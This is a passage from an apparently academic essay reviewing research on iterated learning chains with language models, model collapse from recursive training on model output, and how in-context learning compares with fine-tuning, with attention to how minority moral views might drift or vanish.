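Zhu and Griffiths applied the theorem to GPT-4. In one task they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then drew a new current age at random between 1 and that prediction and asked again. The current age served as the data and the prediction as the hypothesis. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task and set the temperature to 1 so that the answers would resemble samples from a posterior. Because the weights are fixed, every step uses the same model, which helps to satisfy a condition of the theorem. Zhu and Griffiths also rely on the fixed weights to avoid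 model collapse.

Besides lifespans, the everyday quantities included box-office takings, the length of poems and baking times for cakes. GPT-4's most common final predictions matched those from earlier experiments on people. The distributions differed more for the reigns of Pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate, while GPT-4's predictions were more sensible.

In the causal strength task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had switched on without a protein and how many of another 16 had switched on with it. It then estimated the protein's effect. The chains settled by the seventh or eighth step, and the resulting distributions looked like those from people, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye.

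As a harder test, they also checked whether the recovered prior could predict new causal judgements by GPT-4. For proteins that switch a gene on, its typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, its error was slightly higher than the uniform prior's (0.27 against 0.26), but its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgements (0.79 against 0.72). The recovered prior was therefore only a little more useful than the uniform one.

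The method is attractive for questions that a model avoids when asked directly. GPT-4 tended not to give definite answers about speculative events, but its chains gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. A researcher might hope to use chains in the same way for moral questions that a model avoids.

### Copying that looks like a prior

Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the number of heads in 10 coin flips and asked it to predict the number in another 100. They then drew the next 10 flips using the predicted proportion as the probability of heads. The chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, which they interpreted as a prior that favours heavily biased coins. Chains run with people show the same pattern.

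Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose the model has no expectations about coins and simply repeats the proportion it sees, so that 6 heads in 10 becomes 60 in 100. The next 10 flips might happen to give 7 heads, and the next prediction would then be 70. Eventually a draw gives 0 or 10 heads, and the chain stays at that extreme. If p is the proportion of heads, p(1 − p) is zero at both extremes and shrinks by a tenth per round on average, so about 28% of it is left after 12 rounds. Many chains therefore end up at or near the extremes even though the model has no prior in favour of them.

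Copying is detectable because the share of chains that end at all heads equals the average proportion of heads they started with. When a chain samples from a posterior instead, its starting point eventually stops affecting the results. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting number of heads and compared the results for six models.

GPT-4o-mini's end states depended on the start, as expected from copying. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, each model's chains reached the same distribution from every start. The two Claude models' chains clustered around half heads and Llama's leaned towards tails, and none of the three distributions was U-shaped. GPT-4o's chains nearly always ended at all heads. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. On lifespans, the end states didn't depend on the starting values for any of the six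 models.

Cui and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so they haven't shown that its U-shape came from copying. But copying would also have produced a roughly symmetrical U, because Zhu and Griffiths started their coins at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which average one half.

A chain can forget its start and still give a poor estimate of the model's prior. The learners who pick the most likely hypothesis also forget where they started, but they end at 0.9 or 0.5 when the prior is 0.7. Cui and Yu acknowledge that a deterministic process might pass their test, but reply that this usually indicates a specific prior. That seems right, though the end state can still greatly overstate or understate the prior's strength. The same caution applies to the attractors that Perez and colleagues measured in rewritten text, because an attractor's strength also measures how far the chain has forgotten its start.

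### Amplification and filtering

Ren, Guo and colleagues drew a different lesson from iterated learning in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assume that each learner picks the most likely hypothesis. Their main proposition is that after enough generations, nearly all the probability falls on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. A small preference would therefore grow until the alternatives vanished. If learners filter out unsuitable hypotheses at every generation, that hypothesis is a peak of the prior among those that remain.

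The proof assumes that the learners are Bayesian and share a prior, that the filter either keeps or rejects each hypothesis outright, and that each generation passes on enough examples. The last assumption is in tension with the conclusion because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a great many examples outweigh the prior, so each learner ends up close to its predecessor and change is slow.

The promise example shows why it is safer to treat the proposition as a tendency than as a law. If learners pick the most likely hypothesis and pass on any odd number of statements, the chain spends half its time on each view, however long it runs. Griffiths and Kalish make a weaker claim about learners who pick the most likely hypothesis. They expect the chain to settle into a distribution centred roughly on the hypotheses with the highest prior, and they note that no explicit result covers the general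 case in which learners choose among discrete hypotheses.

To test the idea, Ren and colleagues had models infer rules about which objects turn on a light. At each step, the model saw a few examples, wrote down a rule and used it to make up new examples for the next step. Each of the five objects could be "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there were 243 possible rules. The model's probabilities were spread over many rules at first but gradually concentrated on very few.

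They then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. The sentence had nothing to do with the light, but it made the models more likely to write rules in which the screen was "off". The chains amplified this preference, and more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence against it.

Filtering changed the outcome in another version, where the models started from eight examples. After the last step of unfiltered chains, the rules from Claude 3 Haiku correctly explained an average of 6.4 examples. The average rose to 7.0 when the model checked its own rules and to 7.5 when an outside program checked them. For an older version of GPT-3.5, the scores were 4.8, 7.0 and 7.7. Both checks compared each new rule with the original eight examples, so they also brought the original evidence back at every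 step, which a bare transmission chain never does.

In a second task, models invented acronyms, and each generation learned from 20 that the previous one had written. Between 10% and 50% of the starting acronyms spelled common words, and this share grew from almost every starting mix, to between 44% and 98%. When Ren and colleagues passed on only acronyms that didn't spell common words, the share was only 22% to 50%, so the filter mostly held the bias back but didn't remove it.

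Ren and colleagues argue that the theory extends to training, because any method that makes a model more likely to produce its predecessor's text will favour whatever hypotheses would have generated that text. They tested this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each question, another model ranked them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became training data. Over repeated rounds the answers grew much longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth.

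This is weaker support for the theory than the rule experiments provide. The judge chose the winning answers in every round, so the growth may reflect the judge's preference for long answers rather than a bias in the model that wrote them. Training also continued from the latest weights, whereas the proposition assumes that every learner starts from the same prior. The posterior of one round therefore becomes the prior of the next, and the process has no fixed prior to return to. Retraining from the same base model each time fits the theory better. Even then, training may resemble choosing the most likely hypothesis more than sampling one, as Griffiths and Kalish suggest for neural networks, in which case the end state would depend on how much text each generation passes on.

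### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

Zhu and Griffiths say their key assumption is that a model's answers approximate samples from a posterior. Others have since tested whether in-context learning follows Bayes' rule, with mixed results.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) based a test on the fact that a Bayesian learner can't gain information from data it made up. Suppose a model has seen 50 patients in a drug trial, and the order of the patients doesn't matter. If it invents another 20 and adds them to the prompt, its prediction for the next patient may change in a single run, but the average over many runs should stay the same. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral roughly passed this test when they invented only a little data, but their predictions drifted when they invented more. The finding is relevant to chains because a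 model in a chain also reads its own output, although each output replaces the earlier text instead of adding to it.

Those models are now old, and later studies give the assumption somewhat more support. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with poor priors about coins but then update them in a broadly Bayesian way. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models are more consistent with the theorem. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that models usually update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. After a series of flips, small models stayed too close to the middle, while large ones often became far too confident.

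The last two findings can both be true, because the 2025 study measured the correlation between expected and actual updates, which can be perfect even when every update is twice as large as it should be. The size of the updates does affect the outcome of a chain. If the learners in the promise example are overconfident and square the posterior odds before sampling, the final share of lenient learners is 0.72 with one statement per step and 0.78 with two, so the result again depends on the amount of text.

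In the newest test, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. With those tools, they could closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior in the part of the study that compared models with a correct posterior. Their result shows that current models can do the calculation when a task calls for it, but not whether they apply an unstated prior in this way when asked to tidy up a paragraph.

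Guo and colleagues think exact Bayesian updating may not be necessary. They cite evidence that similar dynamics arise in learners that adjust step by step, as neural networks do, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to produce them. This process may well make a chain drift in a consistent direction, but the overconfident learners show that it doesn't guarantee that the end state equals the prior.

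### What "rephrase this" asks for

The theorem describes a learner who treats data as evidence about something hidden. Predicting a lifespan from an age fits this description well. Rephrasing a paragraph fits it less well, because the model only has to restate the paragraph, without having to draw a conclusion from it.

One can still stretch the theorem to cover rephrasing by treating a passage's meaning as the hypothesis and its wording as the data. The model infers what the writer meant and rewords it. But the prior then consists of the model's expectations about what people mean when they submit text for rephrasing. A model might expect most passages about promises to take the lenient view, and its chains might drift that way, even if it defended the strict view whenever someone asked for its own opinion.

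Rephrasing also lets the model determine the likelihood. Zhu and Griffiths drew the coin flips and ages for each step themselves. In a text chain, the model both reads and writes, and it may not produce statements with the same probabilities it uses to interpret them. Suppose that learners in the promise example expect statements to match a hypothesis 80% of the time but make matching statements 95% of the time. Even if they sample perfectly, the chain with one statement per step ends at 0.76 rather than at their prior.

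Perez and colleagues avoid these difficulties by speaking only of fixed points, because they think it may be a mistake to attribute priors to language models as one does to people. But a fixed point only describes where one model's chain settles under one instruction. A prior should also help predict what the model does in other tasks, which is what someone interested in future models wants to know.

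The evidence that such priors carry over is weak. The prior that Zhu and Griffiths recovered predicted GPT-4's other judgements only slightly better than a uniform prior did. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) compared two ways of finding a model's expectations about medical and other numerical data. The first was to ask the model how strongly each factor should affect the outcome. The second was to infer those strengths from predictions the model made without any examples. The inferred priors were less informative than the stated ones, and when the models then saw real data, they approximated Bayesian inference only inconsistently.

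### A moral prior that depends on the prompt

In the theory of Ren and colleagues, the prior is the model's distribution over hypotheses after it has read the instruction. Their sentence about the screen changed the prior but not the weights. A moral prior in this sense depends on both the model and the prompt. The same model may have one prior about promises when it writes for a law journal and another when it writes a bedtime story. A chain can't separate the model's contribution from the prompt's because the instruction stays the same throughout.

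One response is to average over prompts, as Capstick and colleagues did when they built each of their stated priors from 100 rewordings of the task. For moral text, however, the prompts differ in much more than wording, and someone would have to decide how to weight the law journal against the bedtime story. The weights depend on what people will use the model for.

Griffiths and Kalish suggest a more modest meaning of "prior" that suits language models better. They treat it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, whatever the reason, including limits on memory. An experimenter could measure this directly by counting how many passages defending the strict view a model must read before its own writing about promises turns strict, then repeating the count under different instructions. If the counts were similar, and chains under those instructions also ended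 in similar places, it would be reasonable to speak of the model's moral prior. If they differed widely, each chain would have revealed an expectation tied to its own instruction.

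## What happens to models trained repeatedly on model output

In recursive training, a model can learn errors from the output of the model before it. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this danger in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They describe an early stage of model collapse, in which models lose information about rare content, and a late stage, in which the output looks little like the original data and often varies much less.

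### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that can build up over generations. The main one comes from finite samples. If one statement in 1,000 defends an unusual moral view, a random sample of 1,000 statements will miss that view about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample will have no evidence that anyone holds it. Larger samples make these losses rarer.

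Another kind of error occurs when a model class is too limited to represent the data, however much of it the model sees. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one bell curve to data with two peaks. Similarly, a model that could represent only one typical attitude to promises would turn a population of strict and lenient writers into one of moderate writers. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the second model learns from data that already has a single peak and can fit it perfectly.

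Imperfect training is the remaining source of error. Even with unlimited data and a flexible model, the training procedure favours some solutions over others. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates one approximation error in diffusion models, which developers often use to generate images. That error alone makes successive models drift from the original data, even though each round of training includes some new real examples.

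### The experiment with OPT-125m

For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity on the original articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

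Fine-tuning on the human articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points when the runs used no original data after the first generation, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it. Given a prompt about who built medieval church towers, the first model wrote muddled sentences about Perpendicular architecture, and the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

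This kind of repetition is common in small models, so Shumailov and colleagues also ran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. The penalty made the results worse, roughly doubling the perplexity.

They generated text with beam search, which probably contributed to the loss of rare content. Beam search tracks several likely continuations and returns the most probable, whereas their theory assumes random sampling. Because it avoids unusual wording, it would reduce rare content even if every model had learned its data perfectly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) makes the same point about low temperatures and similar settings, which remove rare content from the text before the next model trains on it.

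### A minority view in 100 statements

A hypothetical example shows the effect of sampling error alone. Suppose 10% of statements about promises express the strict view that promises always bind. Each model trains on 100 statements, learns the share of strict ones exactly, and writes 100 new statements, each with that probability of being strict. The next model trains only on those.

If the current share is p, the expected share in the next batch is also p, so nothing pushes the strict view up or down. But the actual share varies by chance, typically by about three percentage points in the first generation. A useful measure of diversity is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two randomly chosen statements disagree. Writing p′ for the next share, the expected diversity is

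E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/100)

Each generation therefore removes 1% of the expected diversity, and after 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left.

After 100 generations, the strict view's average share over all the runs is still 10%, but individual runs differ widely. The strict view has vanished in about 78% of runs and taken over completely in about 2%, and both views survive in the other 20%. Eventually one view takes over in every run, after about 65 generations on average. The probability that it is the strict view is 10%, the same as its starting share. Shumailov and colleagues prove the general version of this last result.

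*Context Collapse* (2026) argues that research on collapse should look more at what almost every run does and less at averages over runs, because a developer who trains a series of models gets only one run. An experimenter who averaged the strict view's share over many runs would see no change, even though most of the models no longer expressed it.

Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher process and use it to describe how a gene variant can spread or disappear by chance alone. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, showed that Bayesian learners who pass on the frequencies of competing words follow the same mathematics. Their learners also have a prior, which acts like mutation and can bring back a variant that has died out.

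Suppose that each learner in the promise example has a prior worth ten extra statements, one strict and nine lenient. A learner that reads 100 lenient statements will estimate the strict share at 1/110, or 0.9%, rather than zero. Its own batch of 100 has a 60% chance of including at least one strict statement. In the long run these learners keep about 95% of the original diversity. The strict share fluctuates around the prior's 10%, though, and a prior that favoured the lenient view more heavily would pull it lower, for the reasons given in the previous section.

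Real networks fall between these cases. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with the Wright–Fisher process and finds that networks that generate sequences lose diversity more slowly than the process predicts. These networks assign some probability to items that were not in their training data, which helps preserve diversity, but some of that diversity is spurious.

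New human text also changes the outcome. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that the long-run behaviour is qualitatively different if an outside source, however small, keeps adding samples. If one of the 100 statements in each batch came from a human population that was still 10% strict, the strict view could always return. But a strict human statement would arrive only once every ten generations on average, so the view would often be missing.

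### Replacing old data or keeping it

Suppose instead that every batch stays in a growing pool and each model trains on the whole pool, not only the latest batch. The new batch makes up half of the pool in the first generation, a third in the next, and about 1% after 100 generations. Its random errors therefore have less effect each time, and over 99% of the diversity survives however long the process runs. The table compares this with the other versions of the promise example.

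| What each model trains on | Expected diversity left after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| The latest 100 statements | 37% |
| 99 model-written statements and 1 new human one | 68% |
| 90 model-written statements and 10 new human ones | 95% |
| The latest 100 statements, with a prior worth ten more | 95% |
| All statements so far | 99% |

By the end, the original 100 statements make up only about 1% of the pool. This small share is enough because the early model-written batches, which are still close to the originals, also keep the average from drifting.

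Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the two policies on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then had it write a new collection of the same size. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

When new stories replaced old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting held-out stories from the original collection. When the stories accumulated, the models did as well as the first model or slightly better. Both results held for every model size and both sampling temperatures. With replacement, the models deteriorated faster at the lower temperature, which fits the concern about cautious decoding.

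The models that kept the old text also had more data to train on. To check whether quantity explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with a new synthetic collection each time, but made each collection as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the old text had a benefit beyond adding data.

They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let c be the error of the first model, which depends on the noise, the number of inputs and the size of the batch. After n generations, the expected errors are

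replacing: c · n

accumulating: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first grows without limit, reaching 100c after 100 generations, while the second never exceeds about 1.65c. This is because, as in the promise example, batch i makes up a fraction 1/i of the pool when it arrives. Since the error is squared, the batch's noise is weighted by only 1/i².

This proof covers random noise, but models may also have consistent biases. Suppose each model expresses the strict view 5% less often than its training data do, so that a share of 10% becomes 9.5%. After 100 generations of replacement, the expected share is 0.06%. In the growing pool it is still 8.1%, but it falls to 0.8% if each new batch is as large as everything written before it. Accumulation slows the bias but does not cancel it, and slows it much less when model-written text grows very quickly.

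The experiments are also limited as evidence about human writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the "real" data were synthetic from the start and probably already lacked some unusual content. The main measure was average prediction error, which changes little when rare content disappears. In a similar experiment with images of faces, accumulation preserved the broad differences between faces, but the models stopped generating details such as glasses and accessories, and the error still rose slowly.

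A developer who wants each model to improve on the last also needs more than a stable error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on an accumulated mixture can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* tested Llama-3-8B on school mathematics after fine-tuning it on accumulated synthetic problems. The model improved at some things it already did well, such as questions about money, and got worse at weaker skills, such as algebra. An overall mathematics score could easily hide these changes, and an overall score for moral reasoning could hide similar ones.

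### Eight meanings of model collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data, whether a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. One defines it as a change in how much a model gains from additional data. The other four describe changes in the output: its variety shrinks to nothing, distinct clusters vanish or blend together, rare content disappears, or the models produce things unlike anything in the original data.

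These differences have led researchers to opposite conclusions from the same results. In an image study by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any rise in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so they took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the OPT-125m experiment. In the 2023 version of that paper, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This isn't collapse by several of the eight definitions, but it is by at least one other, because the later models began to write text that the first model would never have produced. The word "collapse" may therefore suggest a more dramatic change than the experiment found.

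Schaeffer and colleagues also examine how long collapse takes. In the simple process behind the promise example, the expected number of generations before one outcome takes over is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of how varied it is. So 100 statements gave about 65 generations, and 10,000 would give about 6,500. For a corpus as large and varied as the public internet, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

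The calculation is a poor guide to rare views, because whether they survive depends on how many times they occur, not on the size of the corpus. A view that appears once in a million statements has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next million. Schaeffer and colleagues think average error will neither jump catastrophically nor grow without limit if developers keep accumulating data, but they expect some rare content to disappear and say it is unclear how much or how fast.

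Their position seems right on whether synthetic text will make future models useless. It is less reassuring about minority moral views, which are the sort of content they expect to suffer. Rylan Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation paper, so the two papers are not independent judgements of the same evidence.

Recursive training can also damage models quickly in other ways, even when total collapse is slow. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 32,768 real images and repeatedly trained image models on the previous model's pictures. The early models produced new pictures, but within several generations they could only copy their training images. The pictures gathered into tight clusters while their overall spread changed little, so measuring spread alone would not have revealed the problem.

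*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) says the field still lacks a general definition of collapse. Xie and Hu (2026) describe collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. This is true of the simple sampling process, but not necessarily of learners that return to a fixed prior.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives another exception. It studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if everything it learns from traces back to stable sources. The risk comes from sources that drift. A developer who has a fixed model write one training set therefore doesn't face the same risk as one who lets each new model write the data for its successor.

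The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls keeping human data in the mixture the standard remedy, but how much is enough remains an open question. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that a small fixed share may fail to prevent collapse. This is consistent with Borkar's result that even a tiny outside source changes the long-run behaviour. In the promise example, one human statement in each batch prevents permanent extinction but a third of the diversity still disappears, while ten preserve nearly all of it.

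### Retraining the same base model ten times

Guo and colleagues asked which features of language disappear and in what order. They ran the fresh retraining described earlier with two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Mistral, starting from human-written passages.

The main measure was how systematically sentences express meaning. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" have similar meanings and the same grammatical pattern. A text scores high when such matches are common. Human writing scored about 0.43 and the starting passages 0.41. With Llama-2, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Mistral's scores followed nearly the same course.

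Guo and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a theory from research on human language. Learners favour regular patterns, so repeated learning first makes language more systematic. If nothing requires the language to convey information, simplification continues until it destroys useful structure. The rise might instead have come from the models cleaning up irregularities in the human passages, so the researchers started another set of runs from artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

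They then tried selecting which passages to pass on. A larger model scored the passages on whether a reader could extract information from them, whether they were consistent, and whether their meaning survived summarisation. Only the best 70% went into training. The structure score was still 0.48 after ten generations, whereas keeping a random 70% gave 0.33, about the same as no filter. Using a scoring model from a different family gave 0.47, so the benefit didn't depend on both models being versions of Llama.

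The filter helped less with other features. Without it, irregular verb forms became 42.7% less common, as the models wrote "wringed" for "wrung" and "swimmed" for "swam". With it, they became 15.3% less common. The number of different words in use fell from about 28,400 to 14,200 without the filter and to 22,800 with it. The filter also used an outside model in every generation, so the filtered runs were not closed loops.

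The unfiltered runs lost rare constructions first. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was John who left" disappeared well before plain statements. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

Chance alone can explain why rare things vanish first, but not why the irregular verbs declined on average. With sampling error alone, their expected share would have stayed constant, as the strict view's did in the promise example. All five Llama-2 runs ended with similar, much more regular verbs, so the models had a consistent bias towards regularity. If models have a similar bias against a minority moral view, that view will fare worse than in the calculation with 100 statements.

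### Between a chain and full recursive training

In fresh retraining, as in a transmission chain, only text passes from one generation to the next, so the base model's tendencies can influence every generation, somewhat like a fixed prior. The results are consistent with this: the runs from human and artificial passages started at 0.41 and 0.52, respectively, but ended closer together, at 0.31 and 0.33.

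The text in this experiment still has its effect through training, as in full recursive training, so a feature's frequency across the whole training set was what mattered. The experiment lacked only the build-up of changes in the weights.

The irregular verbs also show that returning to the base model doesn't guarantee recovery. Llama-2's general training data must have contained "swam" far more often than "swimmed", and every generation started from that base model. Three passes through the model-written passages were still enough to override what it had learned. In the terms of the promise example, the prior was present but had little weight relative to the new data. A minority moral view might likewise be well represented in a base model's general training and still disappear from what the fine-tuned model writes.

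This evidence is fairly narrow. Guo and colleagues ran each condition with only five random seeds, and they acknowledge that their nominal 95% intervals therefore probably cover the true value only 81% to 83% of the time. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The researchers measured sentence structure only in English, although verbs became more regular in German and Turkish too. They describe the link between fine-tuning and the theory of human language change as a structural correspondence, not a proven equivalence.

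One of their supporting measures, the Zipf exponent, is hard to interpret. It describes how steeply word frequency drops from common words to rare ones. They treat a fall in the exponent as a sign of narrowing, but a lower exponent by itself means that the remaining words occur more evenly. The halving of the vocabulary is clearer evidence that the language became poorer.

None of their measures tracked opinions or arguments. A passage can lose its minority position and still be grammatical, pass a consistency test and be easy to summarise, so even the filter that preserved sentence structure might do nothing to preserve moral disagreement.

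## Whether reading a text in the prompt resembles being trained on it

If a chain of moral passages drifts towards the lenient view of promises, we can learn from the drift how training might change a model only if reading a text in the prompt and training on it change the model's answers in similar ways. There is a mathematical argument that the two are related, but experiments that give a model the same material both ways find large differences, and which way works better depends on the test.

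### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from the rest of the prompt into each token, and a small neural network with fixed weights then processes the result. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that removing some context from the prompt and making a particular change to that network's weights gives the same output.

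Let a be what the attention layer produces for a question on its own, a′ what it produces when the context is present, and W the weights that act on it next. The required change, ΔW, must satisfy

(W + ΔW)·a = W·a′

The smallest change that does so is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here ‖a‖² is the squared length of a, which must not be zero. Multiplying ΔW by a cancels ‖a‖² and leaves W(a′ − a), the difference the context made.

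In an invented example, the attention layer turns each question into two numbers, and a moral essay in the prompt adds 1 to the first. The model then multiplies these numbers by the weights (1, 2) and adds the results. A question that becomes (1, 1) gives 1 + 2 = 3 without the essay and 2 + 2 = 4 with it. The formula adds 0.5 to each weight, which also gives 4 without the essay, since 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.

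| Question | Without the essay | With the essay | Without the essay, using the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The new weights reproduce the essay's effect only on the question they were made for. Weights of (2, 2) would give the right output for the first two questions but not the third, and no pair of weights works for all three. Dherin and colleagues point out that transformers have the same limit. The weight change depends on the question, so a single fixed change generally can't replace the context exactly. Training has to find one set of weights to use for all questions. But Dherin and colleagues found that in a one-layer transformer that predicted numbers, a single change fitted to many questions also worked fairly well on new ones.

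The theorem holds for any prompt and even for a network with random weights, so it doesn't by itself show that reading is a kind of learning. Dherin and colleagues found better evidence in an experiment on a transformer trained to work out linear relationships between numbers. They compared the weight changes implied by reading examples with those made by fine-tuning on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the model's error similarly and pointed in similar directions.

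In ordinary language models, reading examples in the prompt and training on them have less similar effects. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared a model with a few examples of a task in its prompt to a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. The two models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers, differed considerably, especially in the middle layers. With four example sentences labelled positive or negative, Qwen3-4B classified 85% of new sentences correctly when the examples were in the prompt and 65% after fine-tuning.

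Mishra and colleagues next trained the model to reproduce the activations that the prompt had caused, and then fine-tuned it, which raised its accuracy to 90%. The weights could therefore store what the model had gained from reading the prompt, although training it only to give the right answers had not achieved this. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that suitable weight changes exist but not that fine-tuning will find them.

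### Two ways of fitting the data

Another argument for similarity applies however the model works internally. A reader that follows Bayes' rule favours hypotheses that make the text likely. Fine-tuning should do the same, because it raises the probability that the model assigns to the text. Ren and colleagues relied on this argument when they extended their theory from prompts to weight updates.

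The argument assumes that the hypotheses are about the same thing in both cases. Suppose a user pastes in an essay that defends the strict view of promises. The hypothesis "this author holds the strict view" explains the essay well, but it has no bearing on what the model should say about promises. A model trained on many such essays might also learn only how to write them. If both the model that reads the essay and the model trained on such essays fit their data, both could probably continue the essay convincingly. Their verdicts on a new case depend on which explanation of the text each model uses, and the likelihood alone doesn't determine that.

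### The same facts in the prompt and in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can draw conclusions from new facts. The facts used fictional people and nonsense words so that the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, couldn't already know the answers. The model either had the facts in its prompt or was fine-tuned on them, then chose between possible answers.

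| Facts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities | Name a celebrity from a description, having seen only the name followed by the description | Nearly perfect from the prompt, nearly zero after fine-tuning |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reverse the comparison | Better from the prompt, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Draw the conclusion | Much better from the prompt, though fine-tuning beat guessing |
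| 2,200 short articles describing 110 categories of animals and objects | Recognise rephrased facts, reverse them and combine them | Moderately better from the prompt |

The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing on the celebrities because it always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. It had learned this pattern from the form of the examples and followed it instead of using their content.

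The prompt's advantage almost disappeared when the only fact the articles gave about a category was its parent category, and the model had to infer the rest. Fine-tuning could also produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can infer that eagles are birds from their wings, as well as by reversing the first statement. A smaller version of Gemini did worse from the prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including deductions. The larger model's performance from the prompt fell sharply when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

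Lampinen and colleagues then used reading in the prompt to improve training. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and also gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from each document when combined with the others. Fine-tuning on these inferences and the original facts brought the celebrity results close to those from the prompt, and often gave better results than the prompt on the articles. The added text contained only what the original facts implied, but it let the model learn those conclusions directly.

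Something similar could happen with moral text. A human essay might defend a principle about promises and leave readers to apply it. An AI rewrite that spells out what the principle implies for doctors, debtors and friends may affect the verdicts of a model trained on it more than the original would, even though a reader would find the same position in both. The experiments can't confirm this because they tested only one family of models that is now old, and they tested facts rather than values.

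### Learning an invented language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols, mostly digits or letters, and gave between 1 and 1,024 example strings to 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They counted a model as having learned a language if it assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with a single error. On their scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

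After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. With the same number of examples, most models did better with fine-tuning, although a few did nearly as well from the prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar after the model had learned it, fine-tuning and prompting performed about equally, and both handled only the smallest change.

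These findings are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks were different. Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested whether a model could recognise more text of the same kind, which is close to what fine-tuning rewards. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it could use information in a form that didn't appear in the training text. Training on moral essays might therefore make a model very good at writing such essays without making it apply their principles to unfamiliar dilemmas.

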